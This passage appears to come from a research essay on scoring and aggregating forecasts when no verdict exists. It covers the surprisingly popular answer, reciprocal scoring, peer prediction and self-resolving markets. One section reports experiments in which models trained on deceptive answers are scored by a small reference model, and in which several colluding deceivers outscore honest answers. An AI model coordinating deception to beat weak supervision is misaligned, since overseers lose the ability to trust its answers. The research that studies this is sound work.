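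In one study, 720 online workers compared countries by population, films by box-office earnings and paintings by auction price, four at a time. Combining their votes with their predictions of other people's votes recovered the true order better than standard voting rules, which use votes alone. This worked even where the votes and the predictions were each no better than random guesses. The results suggest that an organizer who can ask for a full ranking only once may do better to ask for it in the prediction than in the vote.

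The method has to turn "most people will put A above B" into a percentage, and Hosseini and colleagues tuned that conversion on 15 questions with known answers. An organizer without known answers would have to use settings from another subject or choose them based on early audits.

### Separating shared from private information

Numerical estimates have a similar problem. Palley and Soll (2019), in *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared*, ask each person for an estimate and a prediction of everyone else's average estimate. They use the difference between the two to correct the crowd's average, a procedure they call pivoting.

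For example, suppose a coin lands heads 70% of the time. Everyone sees the same 20 flips, which come up 50% heads, and each person then sees 20 more flips in private. The private flips average about 70% heads over the whole crowd. Each person gives both sets equal weight, so the average estimate is about 60%. A larger crowd doesn't help, because everyone's estimate includes the same unlucky flips.

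People can work out what others will say. Half of each estimate comes from the shared flips, which everyone has seen. The other half comes from private flips, and a person's best guess about those is their own estimate of the coin. The average prediction of others is therefore 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 60% = 55%. The simplest version of the correction, minimal pivoting, adds the gap between the average estimate and the average prediction:

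60% + (60% − 55%) = 65%

This is halfway from the original average to the truth. In general, let w be the weight that people give to the shared information s, and let p be the average of the private information. Then

average estimate = w × s + (1 − w) × p

average prediction = w × s + (1 − w) × average estimate

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

average estimate − average prediction = (1 − w) × (p − average estimate)

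The gap is a fraction 1 − w of the distance from the estimate to the private average, which is close to the truth in a large crowd. Adding the gap once therefore moves the estimate in the right direction without overshooting. An organizer who knew that w was 0.5 could add the gap twice and reach 70%, but organizers usually don't know w.

In Palley and Soll's coin experiments, minimal pivoting helped most when the coin was close to fair and less when it nearly always landed the same way. It also beat simple averaging on cost estimates and sports predictions. *Neutral Pivoting* (Rilling, 2024) proposes a stronger correction, which makes sense given how cautious the minimal one is. But a stronger correction also magnifies mistakes in people's predictions of each other.

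In *Boosting the Wisdom of Crowds Within a Single Judgment Problem*, Palley and Satopää (2023) use the same two questions to weight some people's estimates more heavily than others'. They report that their weights beat existing methods in simulations and experiments. Their software package, metaggR, includes an example about the Three Gorges Dam in which six people give estimates from 50 to 374, with an average of 230. All six expect the others' estimates to be lower than their own, and their predictions average 146. Minimal pivoting would raise the combined estimate to 314, and Palley and Satopää's weights raise it to 329.

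These are large changes, and they depend entirely on how we interpret the gap. Raising the average is right if people expect lower estimates from others because their own private evidence points higher than what everyone knows, but not if they just assume that others underestimate dams.

### Giving more weight to people who expect disagreement

*Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) weights each person by the distance between their own probability and the average probability they expect from others. People who have only common knowledge should expect others to think roughly as they do, so they get little weight, while people whose private evidence changed their mind should expect others to disagree, so they get more.

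Suppose nine people give a statement a 60% chance of being true and expect others to average 58%. A tenth gives it 10% and expects others to average 55%. The simple average is 55%. The new weights are 2 for each of the nine and 45 for the tenth person, so the weighted average is

(9 × 2 × 60% + 45 × 10%) / (9 × 2 + 45) = 24%

Averages of probabilities also tend to be too close to 50%, so Martinie and colleagues push the result toward 0 or 100%. Their formula raises the odds to the power of 2.5, a value they took from an earlier forecasting study. In this example it turns 24% into about 5.5%.

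The researchers tested the method on 500 true-or-false science statements from US school material, at five levels of difficulty. They analyzed answers from 459 online workers, after excluding 41 who admitted to cheating. Each person judged 100 statements. The weighted forecasts had a Brier score 0.062 lower than a simple average pushed toward the extremes in the same way, and 0.034 lower than minimal pivoting with the same push. Both differences were statistically significant. The method still did better when the researchers tuned the rival methods on questions with known answers but left their own unchanged.

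The advantage over simple averaging was about 0.09 on the hardest statements, while the easiest statements showed no clear difference from the adjusted average. We would expect this if the weights identify experts, because nearly everyone is an expert on easy questions. On a set of college basketball forecasts, no method was clearly better than the others. Martinie and colleagues suggest that this crowd contained no experts.

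One weakness is that a person with an eccentric theory who knows that nobody else believes it gets the same weight as the tenth person above. The method relies on people differing from common opinion because they have better evidence, and over many questions that was apparently true often enough to help.

Checking whether the person predicted others' answers accurately would be safer. *Whose data can we trust* uses how accurately people predict others' answers to identify credible survey respondents. The proof above gives a reason to expect this to work. A person who gives the truth a probability of q misses the actual vote by (1 − q) × (t − f), so the people who predict the vote best also give the truth the highest probability. In the Philadelphia example, the no voters are off by five percentage points and the yes voters by 15.

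### How the methods fail

These methods can find knowledge only if somebody in the crowd has it. If 2% of people know a fact, a crowd of 30 has a 55% chance of including none of them.

Even in a large crowd, the rule can miss a right answer that very few people give. Suppose 97% of people give the wrong answer and 3% the right one. Out of caution, the majority predict that 5% will disagree with them, and the minority predict that 10% will share their view. The average prediction for the right answer is slightly above 5%, but that answer gets only 3% of the votes, so the rule selects the wrong answer.

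The rule can also fail when people don't share the same background knowledge. Suppose 10% of people believe a conspiracy theory and expect 20% to agree with them, because they mostly talk to each other. Everyone else expects 6% to believe it. The average prediction is 7.4%, so the theory is surprisingly popular. In the model, everyone agrees on how many people would hold a belief if it were true and how many would if it were false. Here the theory has more support than predicted only because most people underestimate how common the belief is.

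Even with shared background knowledge, the surprisingly popular answer is only the best answer given the crowd's evidence. Prelec and colleagues suggest making this explicit in the question. For example, an organizer could ask whether current evidence makes it more likely than not that global temperature will rise by more than 5%, rather than whether it will.

People who care about the result can also manipulate it. In a crowd of 100 answering the Philadelphia question, 15 yes voters could predict a yes vote of 0% instead of 80%. This would lower the average prediction from 76.5% to 64.5%, just below the actual yes vote, so "yes" would win. Prelec and colleagues suggest guarding against this with the Bayesian truth serum, a payment scheme that rewards honest answers.

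In *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting*, Schoenebeck and Tao (2021) discuss a university department voting on whether to hire someone, a case where payments may not be practical. Some members will always support the candidate, some will always oppose, and the rest want to hire only if the candidate is good. Schoenebeck and Tao design a vote that also asks people to predict each other's answers. They prove that honesty is a strong equilibrium, meaning that no group of voters could all gain by lying together. But everyone has to know how many members are in each camp, and they prove that no such vote can reliably work without that knowledge. A panel of jurors recruited from across an industry might not know this about its members.

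### What two people's predictions can guarantee

Organizers often have two reviewers rather than a large crowd. Kong (2024), in *Peer Expectation in Robust Forecast Aggregation*, asks how much it helps in that case to have each predict the other's answer. Suppose one forecaster gives rain a 70% chance, another gives it 30%, and one of them has seen everything the other has and more. Nobody can tell which one from the forecasts alone. But if each expects the other to say 30%, the one who said 70% must be better informed, because that forecaster understands how the other reached 30% and has a reason to disagree.

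Kong describes an earlier study that applied this reasoning to open questions. When asked which US state is closest to Africa, many people say Florida. Suppose one person says Florida, another says Maine, and each expects the other to say Florida. The person who said Maine expected an answer different from their own, so the method ranks Maine first.

Kong measures the largest possible gap between the organizer's combined forecast and the forecast of someone who knows exactly how both people's evidence relates to the truth. The table converts the squared errors to percentage points. "Independent" means independent given the truth.

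| Situation | Forecasts only | Forecasts and predictions of others |
|---|---|---|
| Two forecasters, one with all the other's evidence and more | At least 15 | 0 |
| Two forecasters with independent evidence | 15 to 16 | 4 to 5 |
| A very large crowd with independent evidence | At least 30 | 0 |

The guarantees no longer hold when pieces of evidence are useful only in combination. Kong gives an example with two coins, where the event happens if the coins land on different sides. Each forecaster sees one coin. Each says 50%, expects the other to say 50%, and expects the other to expect 50%. Together they know the answer for certain, but no one could work it out from their forecasts. Something similar could happen with Samantha's papers if one reviewer knows that a proof depends on a lemma and another knows that the lemma is false, and they would have to talk to each other to find the flaw.

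Yes-or-no recommendations are less informative than probabilities, and the results for them are weaker. Pan, Chen and Kong (2023), in *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information*, imagine two marketing experts who disagree about whether to launch a product now. The first recommends launching and gives a 40% chance that the second will too. The second recommends waiting and gives a 20% chance that the first will recommend launching. The first expert predicted better, having given a 60% chance to the second's actual recommendation, while the second gave only a 20% chance to the first's. One rule is to follow the better predictor, which here means launching.

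If the experts' evidence can overlap in any way, this rule offers no better guarantee than always following the first expert. If their evidence is independent given the truth, the rule does better than any other non-random rule. In the worst case, it is right 33 percentage points less often than someone who knows how the evidence works, compared with 50 points for non-random rules that ignore the predictions. Tossing a coin whenever the experts disagree reduces this shortfall to 25 points, and using the predictions can't improve on that. For two equally skilled experts, the predictions reduce the worst-case shortfall only slightly, from 17.2 points to 16.7.

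A small panel of AI models has the same problem. *Machine--human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) combined marks from three models and had each model predict the marks the others would give. Three votes are too few to compare with predicted percentages, so the researchers averaged the predictions and chose the mark with the highest total, a variant they treat as exploratory. This method picks the answer the models expect to be common, so it can't single out an unexpected answer from a better-informed model.

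### What a crowd can say about Samantha's papers

Suppose most forecasters think a paper deserves an 8 and expect others to agree. One thinks it deserves a 4 but correctly predicts that the others will average about 8. That forecaster understands why the paper looks good and has still rejected it, perhaps because of an error in the proof. An organizer should take this 4 more seriously than a 4 from someone who expected everyone to agree. The prediction of 8 would be much less useful without the forecaster's own score, because someone who had read only the abstract could have made the same prediction.

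Forecasters' predictions of each other's answers are available from the first round, so they can help before anyone has a track record. Audits could then show whether forecasters who expect others to disagree with them come closer to the expert's verdicts, since in some fields they might mostly be people with unfounded views.

The surprisingly popular answer is still a poor substitute for Samantha's verdict. She may spend 40 hours on a paper and find an error that no forecaster noticed, which comparing their opinions could not reveal. She may also share the crowd's mistake. If the judge were a fact-checker who would conclude after an afternoon's work that Philadelphia is the capital, the correct answer, "no", would not predict the verdict.

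## Can forecasts be scored if the expert never gives a verdict?

Some questions will never get a verdict. No expert working today will learn how many people pandemics kill over the next century, and nobody can observe how many Americans would have died in 2020 under a policy the government never adopted. Samantha might retire before she audits any papers. In all these cases, the organizer can only compare forecasts with each other.

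*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) reviews more than 25 schemes for scoring forecasts without a known answer. These schemes could help with forecasts of disasters. A forecaster who expects a pandemic to destroy civilization has no use for a prize paid afterwards, but an organizer who scores forecasts by comparing them with each other can pay immediately.

### Paying people to agree

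The simplest scheme rewards people whose answers match. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a game on this idea, in which two players label the same picture and score points when their labels match. The game collects only common knowledge. Lehmann points out that a player who recognizes an Iberian lynx should still type "lynx", because the other player probably doesn't know the species.

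The economist John Maynard Keynes described the same problem in 1936. In his example, newspaper readers pick the prettiest faces from a page of photographs, and the prize goes to the reader whose picks come closest to everyone's average preference. A reader who wants to win ignores their own taste and picks the faces they think others will pick, knowing that others are doing the same.

*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) uses the example of deaths from pandemics over the next century. Suppose a quick search yields an estimate of 100 million and careful modeling yields 500 million. Two forecasters each get $100 if their answers match, and the modeling takes $30 worth of time. The table shows what one of them earns.

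| | The other answers 100 million | The other answers 500 million |
|---|---|---|
| Searches quickly, answers 100 million | $100 | $0 |
| Models carefully, answers 500 million | −$30 | $70 |

Whether both expect careful work or both expect the quick answer, neither gains by doing something different. But they each earn $30 more when both give the quick answer.

People don't always end up with an uninformative answer, though. In *Two Information Aggregation Mechanisms for Predicting the Opening Weekend Box Office Revenues*, Court, Gillen and colleagues tested a scheme called Guess of Guesses on films more than six months from release in Australia. Participants tried to guess the median of the others' guesses. A line fitted to the guesses explained almost 70% of the variation in the films' revenues. The participants had no obvious number to agree on, so thinking about each film was probably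 the easiest way to predict what others would say.

The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. A fitted line can explain 70% of the variation even if all the guesses are far too high, and the study had no control group. A betting system that paid according to actual revenues was more accurate, but Lehmann notes that it covered different questions, which may have been easier. Lehmann also couldn't tell how well participants understood what they were paid for.

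### Predicting another skilled group

Reciprocal scoring gives more reason to expect careful work. Karger and colleagues recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two teams that can't communicate. Each forecaster earns more the closer their forecast is to the other team's median. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* summarizes the argument that if every team expects the others to aim for accuracy, the most accurate answer is the natural one to converge on.

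Karger and colleagues prove a version of this for three forecasters who win a prize only if all their answers match. If everyone knows that one of them, Anna, always does careful work, the other two have to do it as well. Anna would have much less influence in the design they recommend, because one careful person on a team of 50 barely moves the median. A forecaster would have to expect roughly half of the other team to do careful work to have the same reason to be careful.

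Even hardworking forecasters may have a reason to leave out what only they know. Suppose public data suggest 100 million deaths, and a forecaster's own equally reliable research suggests 140 million. The forecaster's best estimate is 120 million. Forecasters on the other team also average the public figure with their own research. Their research should come out around 120 million on average, so their estimates should average 110 million, and a forecast of 110 million would earn the best score. But if they reason the same way, their forecasts will average 105 million. Each further step of this reasoning halves the distance to 100 million, until the forecasts no longer reflect anyone's own research.

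The formal model in *Reciprocal Scoring* avoids this problem by assuming that forecasters start with no shared information about the answer. The practical remedy is to have large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This doesn't work for a hunch based on 20 years in the field, because others can't look it up.

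### The experiments on reciprocal scoring

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 online participants predict ten quantities for the end of the month, such as the oil price, the temperature in Sydney and the number of new COVID-19 cases in India. One group competed for prizes based on the actual outcomes. A second competed to come closest to the forecasts of 17 "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments. A control group could win the same prizes by lottery. The table gives errors in standard deviations from the control group's mean, so lower is better.

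| Group | Median error | Mean error | Median time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | 0.00 | 37 |
| Scored on outcomes | −0.53 | −0.18 | 41 |
| Scored on superforecasters' forecasts | −0.52 | −0.12 | 44 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.83 | 135 |

By the median, predicting the superforecasters worked as well as predicting the outcomes. The means differ by 0.06, with a standard error of about 0.07, so predicting the superforecasters may still have been moderately worse.

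On a second measure, the reciprocal group did slightly worse than the group scored on outcomes (p = 0.03). That measure sums the squared distances between the outcome and each of a participant's five percentile estimates. It isn't a proper scoring rule, because a participant would do best by giving the same number five times. The reciprocal group's typical range was wider on eight of the ten questions and the same on the other two, which may explain its worse result.

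The experiment shows that people will work for this kind of prize, but it hardly tests Keynes's objection. The superforecasters were competing for prizes based on real outcomes, so they had no reason to settle on a convenient answer. The instructions also told participants that the best way to win was "by being as accurate as possible". Lehmann adds that the participants were predicting a separate panel, whereas the basic idea is for two groups to predict each other.

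Two teams did predict each other in the researchers' other study, in August 2020. About a dozen strong forecasters on each team spent two weeks estimating US deaths from COVID-19 and the effects of 13 policies or bundles of policies if the government adopted them at once. The organizers could ask directly about cause and effect because no outcome has to settle the question. An ordinary conditional forecast might associate a mask mandate with more deaths, since governments are more likely to impose one when many people are dying.

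The teams' rankings of the policies by lives saved in 2020 correlated at 0.83. A bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order ranked first, with a forecast of more than 40,000 lives saved, and a $20 billion vaccine prize ranked last. Later research supported the low rankings for contact tracing and bans on large gatherings, but found only weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had ranked highest among single policies.

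The forecasters' agreement did not guarantee accuracy, and reciprocal scoring does not penalize a team for making the same mistake as the other team. The forecasters' median estimate of deaths in 2020 was about 280,000, but the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths and put only a 5% chance on more than 300,000, but nearly 317,000 people had died that year by the end of September.

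Of the 19 forecasters who completed an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 said they had always reported their exact beliefs and seven said they sometimes hadn't. The most common reason, which seven people gave, was that their own team's median was a good guide to the other team's even if it was inaccurate. Four thought the other team was biased, and three thought they had information it lacked. The seven who sometimes misreported estimated that their forecasts differed from their beliefs by 15% on average, so the distortion looks real but modest.

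Lehmann also describes a 2025 study by Pavel Atanasov and colleagues on low-probability events. They used proxy scoring, which scores each person against a combination of everybody's forecasts. Proxy scoring produced more accurate forecasts than no scoring did, and was about as good as the Brier score.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving judgments of existential risk*, argue that reciprocal scoring suits questions about human extinction, where feedback comes slowly or never. They would also use it for judgments that tournaments usually leave out, such as how insightful an explanation is or how much a proposed measure would reduce a risk.

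According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 169 superforecasters and subject experts forecast risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. They also predicted each other's forecasts. Those most worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. That would lower their scores under reciprocal scoring, which grades people on how well they predict others' forecasts, but it doesn't show whether they were wrong about the risk.

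By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's short-range questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, but both underestimated progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports the probabilities they had assigned to the scores language models actually reached on three tests.

| Test | Superforecasters | Experts |
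|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |

Suppose one participant had given the MATH result a 50% chance and another 10%. Their Brier penalties, based on what happened, would be 0.25 and 0.81. Their squared distances from the superforecasters' 9.3% would be 0.17 and almost zero. An organizer who uses superforecasters as the reference for questions about AI in 2100 would reward forecasters like the second participant, and might never find out if those like the first were more accurate.

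### Paying for information instead of agreement

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, pays people for answers that help predict someone else's. Suppose half of all papers are good, and reviewers like 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. By Bayes' rule, a reviewer who likes a paper should give a 66% chance that a second reviewer will like it too, and one who dislikes it should give a 41% chance. The organizer does this calculation. If a reviewer reports liking a paper, the organizer enters a forecast of 66% on their behalf and uses the Brier score to grade it against the second reviewer's report.

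If the second reviewer is honest, the first does best by being honest too. A first reviewer who likes the paper expects a penalty of 0.22 for saying so and 0.29 for saying the opposite. But if both reviewers say they like every paper, whatever they think of it, the organizer enters 66% each time and the penalty is always 0.34², or about 0.12. Honest reviewers average 0.23, about twice as much.

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes the usual solution, which is to use many similar questions. For instance, an organizer could pay reviewers for how often they agree about the same paper, minus how often their reports match on different papers. In the example, honest reviewers agree on 63% of papers, and their reports on two different papers match 50.5% of the time, so they earn 12.5 points. Reviewers who say they like every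 paper match 100% of the time in both cases and earn nothing. This method requires many similar questions, which exist for Samantha's papers but not for the death toll from pandemics over the next century.

The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec introduced in 2004, works with a single question and a large crowd. Like the surprisingly popular rule, it asks people for an answer and a prediction of everyone else's answers. A person's score has two parts:

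answer score = ln(actual share giving that answer / geometric mean of the predicted shares)

prediction score = sum over all answers of actual share × ln(predicted share / actual share)

In the Philadelphia example, 35% said no, and the geometric mean of the predicted shares was 23%. Everyone who said no gets ln(0.35/0.23), or 0.42, and everyone who said yes gets −0.16. Those who said no also predicted the vote better, so their prediction score is −0.01, compared with −0.06 for those who said yes. People who know that Harrisburg is the capital can therefore score higher by answering no, even though they expect to be in the minority.

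In theory, honesty is an equilibrium here too, if people share the same background beliefs. A 2017 study by Morgan Frank and colleagues found that the method made answers in online surveys more honest. But Lehmann judges the evidence for these schemes overall to be "sparse and weak", and doesn't yet recommend them for science, policy or business, mainly because they are complex. Few survey respondents will work out a geometric mean, and a payment can't change the behavior of people who don't understand how their answers affect it.

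### A market that settles on its own last forecast

Srinivasan and colleagues deal with private information by letting the person who serves as the reference see everyone else's forecasts. Traders arrive one at a time, look at the earlier forecasts, and each give a probability. After each forecast, the market closes with a small probability α. The last k traders get a flat fee. Everyone else gets

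payment = r × ln(q / p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q) / (1 − p))

where p is the forecast before the trader arrived, q is the trader's own forecast, and r is the last trader's. This is the logarithmic score with the last forecast in place of the outcome, minus what the previous forecast would have scored. A trader who moves the forecast from 50% to 60% earns 0.10 if the last trader says 80%, and loses 0.10 if the last trader says 30%.

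Honest traders should expect the last forecast, on average, to equal their own, for the same reason that Van Nostrand's distributions had to average out to her current view. Later traders will use the same evidence and add more, which could move the forecast either way.

A trader might profit by misleading later traders. Suppose the market starts at 50%, and everyone knows that the first trader's evidence points to either 49% or 99%. The second and last trader knows almost nothing. If the first trader's evidence points to 49%, reporting 49% earns almost nothing, but falsely reporting 99% earns 0.64 because the last trader will believe it.

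That is why the payment depends on someone at least k places later. The traders in between bring their own evidence, which gradually outweighs a false report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a trader's expectation of the last forecast can differ from the trader's own belief by at most

¼ × [(1 − η)/η − η/(1 − η)] × (1 − δ)ᵏ

Here η is the smallest probability of any piece of evidence, and 1 − δ measures how similar the evidence looks whether the answer is yes or no. Suppose each trader sees one clue that points to the right answer with the same known probability. The formula then gives the number of later traders that guarantees a difference of no more than one percentage point:

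| Each clue is right | Later traders needed |
|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 11 |
| 70% of the time | 45 |
| 60% of the time | 149 |

Fewer may be enough in practice, but the required number is large when evidence is weak, as it usually is for questions about the distant future. Srinivasan and colleagues suggest setting α to 1/(T + k) for a market that should score about T traders. With T = 20 and k = 45, the market would attract 65 traders on average, and each would have about a 50% chance of getting only the flat fee. Because the closing time is random, traders can't know that their forecasts won't be scored.

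Honesty also depends on traders sharing the same starting beliefs, reasoning correctly, and caring only about their expected payment. Their evidence must be independent given the true answer, which rules out clues that are useful only in combination. Different evidence must lead to different forecasts, so that later traders can work out what earlier ones knew.

Traders can still coordinate on repeating the current forecast, but then nobody improves it and their scored payments are zero. This answers Keynes's objection better than the original form of peer prediction does, although a late trader may not earn much more than zero by doing research. If the organizer scored each trader against someone a fixed even number of places later, traders could alternate between 0% and 100% and all earn unlimited amounts. Scoring everyone against the last trader prevents this.

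Srinivasan and colleagues call testing the design the most important next step. The closest recent evidence comes from *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), in which language models received private clues and traded in a prediction market. The typical market combined the clues well in easy cases, but did worse when traders had to reason through more than two levels of what others know about each other. People seem to have a similar limit. Letting the models talk to each other or giving them feedback on past performance didn't help, though more capable models did better. This is a problem for a market that relies on traders to infer each other's evidence from prices. But it may help reciprocal scoring, because forecasters who stop after one or two steps of this reasoning won't discard all their private research.

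*Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a different kind of self-settling market. Gains and losses would depend on the information that experts provide, and the market would need to process only public information. The model is so far theoretical.

### Language models as the reference

Peer prediction may suit language models better than people, because models can answer thousands of questions and training can make them respond to complicated reward rules. In *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, Chen, Zhu and Han (2025) have several models evaluate another model's answers, and reward each evaluator for how much its evaluations reveal about the other evaluators'. They prove that models learning from these rewards converge on a truthful equilibrium.

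Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a small model as the reference for larger ones. The small model estimates the probability of model B's answer to a question, then does so again after reading model A's answer. Model A's score is

ln P(B's answer, given A's answer) − ln P(B's answer)

averaged over the other participants. The small model never has to decide who is right. It only has to find honest answers more useful than deceptive ones for predicting what others say.

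To test the method, the researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each of 120,000 pairs. This restored most of the lost accuracy, even though the reference model was only about a sixtieth the size of the trained model. Training on the direct judgments of a 7-billion-parameter model worked less well.

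The correlation between average scores and average accuracy varied greatly by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.75 in physics, but 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. Qiu and colleagues suspect that models' starting beliefs differ more outside science and mathematics, so the theory's assumption of shared beliefs would fit less well there. If so, the method is weakest on the questions for which organizers most need a substitute for an expert.

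Qiu and colleagues also tested groups with several deceptive participants. With a 7-billion-parameter reference model and four participants, deceptive answers scored higher than honest ones once two of the participants were deceptive. With a much smaller reference model, honest answers still scored higher when there were two deceivers, but results were mixed with three. Their proofs cover only a participant who deceives alone, so Keynes's objection applies to language models as well.

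### Adding a few real verdicts

Even a small chance of a real verdict gives forecasters a reason to be honest whatever others do, as with random audits. In Lehmann's example, researchers will try to replicate at least one of ten studies. Karger and colleagues' first experiment may be the best evidence for this approach, because the superforecasters who served as the reference could themselves win prizes based on real outcomes.

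An organizer who can get any real verdicts is probably better off paying forecasters only for matching those verdicts, and not also for agreeing with each other. In the example of the two forecasters who can answer 100 million or 500 million, suppose an expert panel has a 1% chance of settling the question. If the only prize is for matching the panel, it has to exceed $3,000 to cover the $30 cost of careful work. If there is also a $100 prize for matching the other forecaster, who is expected to give the quick answer, the careful forecaster gives up that $100 as well, so the panel's prize has to exceed $13,000.

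## What happens when the forecasts influence the judge?

An audit is a fair test of the forecasts only if the judge would have reached the same verdict without them. Suppose forecasters expect Samantha to give a paper an 8, and she gives it an 8 after reading their comments. The matching score doesn't show whether they predicted her judgment or influenced it.

Forecasters can influence the judge in three ways. One might rerun a paper's analysis and post the result, which saves her hours and should improve her verdict. She might see the average forecast of 8 and move her own score toward it without learning anything about the paper, an effect psychologists call anchoring. Or someone who has bet on an 8 might write a comment meant to persuade her to give that score.

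Traders can make good money by persuading the judge. Suppose a trader holds 1,000 contracts that each pay ten cents per point of Samantha's score. A comment that raises her score by half a point earns the trader $50. If the organizer multiplies payments by ten because only 10% of papers are audited, the same comment earns $500 on an audited paper. The organizer should therefore close both comments and forecasts before drawing the ten papers to audit, so that nobody can save their advocacy for those papers.

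### Evidence without opinions

The organizers of the Foretold trial wanted Van Nostrand to benefit from the forecasters' research without adopting their conclusions. They gave her the sources and models from the comments, but first removed all probabilities and any opinions that generalized from the evidence. For example, one forecaster had written that the claim about British law seemed more likely true than not, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the monarch and gentry and made merchants more powerful. Van Nostrand saw the statement about the two events but not the conclusion. She saw the full comments and the forecasts only after reaching each verdict. She could then revise it, but she changed none of the eight.

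That is mildly reassuring, but a judge who revises 30% of her verdicts after seeing forecasts would still have about a 6% chance of leaving eight in a row unchanged. In this case, the forecasts were also already fairly close to the judge's verdicts, so she had little reason to revise them.

Removing the opinions also didn't make the evidence neutral, because the edited comment about British law still contained only facts that favor the claim. *Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* acknowledges that the judge and the forecasters relied partly on the same selection of evidence, which could make the forecasts a "self-fulfilling prophecy". If all the forecasters overlooked an important source, Van Nostrand was more likely to overlook it too, and their forecasts would look better than they were.

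The shared research probably helped Van Nostrand. She thought it saved her between zero and 60 minutes per claim, though she didn't keep the notes needed to estimate an average. She spent about 45 minutes on each claim, so withholding the comments could have made some verdicts much slower or much worse.

The payment rules rewarded forecasters for beating the average forecast, so a comment that helped other forecasters cost its author money, while one that moved the judge toward the author's forecast could earn the author some. Several people wrote detailed comments anyway. The organizers suggest that this may have been because the commenters knew Van Nostrand would read them. They may also have only wanted to be helpful.

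### How far advice moves experts

Anchoring is easiest to see when the number contains no information. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) describes a 2006 study in which experienced legal professionals chose sentences closer to a number they had just rolled with dice. The answers of Jev, the AI model the paper tests, shifted in the same direction, so using a machine as the judge wouldn't necessarily prevent anchoring.

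A forecast from skilled people contains information, which makes its influence harder to measure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images. Two weeks later the experts repeated the task with an AI system's estimates on the screen. The formula that best fitted their second estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's, which the researchers interpret as moderate anchoring. The AI's weight was 0.48 when the experts had ten seconds per image and 0.41 when they had no time limit.

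But the AI's estimates would have had a positive weight even if the experts had never seen them. Let T be the true percentage, and suppose the expert's two estimates are T + e₁ and T + e₂, while the AI's is T + a. If the errors are independent, the best way to predict the second estimate is to predict T. If e₁ and a are also equally large on average, and T varies widely across images, the best prediction of T is about halfway between the first estimate and the AI's. The fitted weights would then be close to 0.5 and 0.5 even if the AI had no influence on the experts. Experts probably repeat some of their errors on the same image, which would raise the weight on their own first estimate. Measuring how much of the 0.44 is due to influence would require a comparison group that made both estimates without seeing the AI's.

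With the AI, the experts' average error fell from 13.6 points to 11.7 without a time limit, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with one. But on the question of whether a sample contained enough tumor cells for DNA sequencing, 38 of the 560 assessments changed from right to wrong when the AI's estimate was wrong, while 29 changed from wrong to right when it was correct.

Random assignment gives clearer evidence. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half could consult ChatGPT's normal recommendations on six cases. The other half could consult recommendations for the same cases, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of them. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. If the errors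 did no harm on the other three cases, scores on the affected ones were about 28 points lower. The physicians didn't have to use the advice, though NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% did.

Seeing the evidence behind a recommendation might help experts notice when it is wrong. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 46 physicians, who answered dermatology questions, saw an AI system's answers with their sources, and could then revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The table shows how they responded when the AI disagreed with them, depending on whether they thought at least one source supported its answer.

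| | Thought a source supported the AI | Thought no source did |
|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, AI right: adopted the AI's answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Physician right, AI wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Evidence that seemed good but supported a wrong answer was very persuasive. The researchers didn't assign the sources at random, and a physician who was already wavering may have judged them more generously, so the table probably exaggerates their effect. The result is still a reason for concern about the Foretold procedure, which removed the forecasters' opinions but kept the evidence they had chosen. Explanations may not help much either. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't eliminate the effect.

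Having the judge decide first is the most obvious protection. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites earlier research in which people over-relied on AI less often if they had to commit to an answer before seeing its recommendation. The Foretold organizers used the same order, but it protects less well when the advice is a forecast of the judge's own verdict, because good forecasts share the judge's biases. If Samantha overrates papers from famous universities, the forecasts will seem to confirm her scores when she looks at them. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes a similar "false confirmation" among pathologists, where an AI estimate that matched a pathologist's mistake reinforced it.

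### Showing jurors a forecast of their own answer

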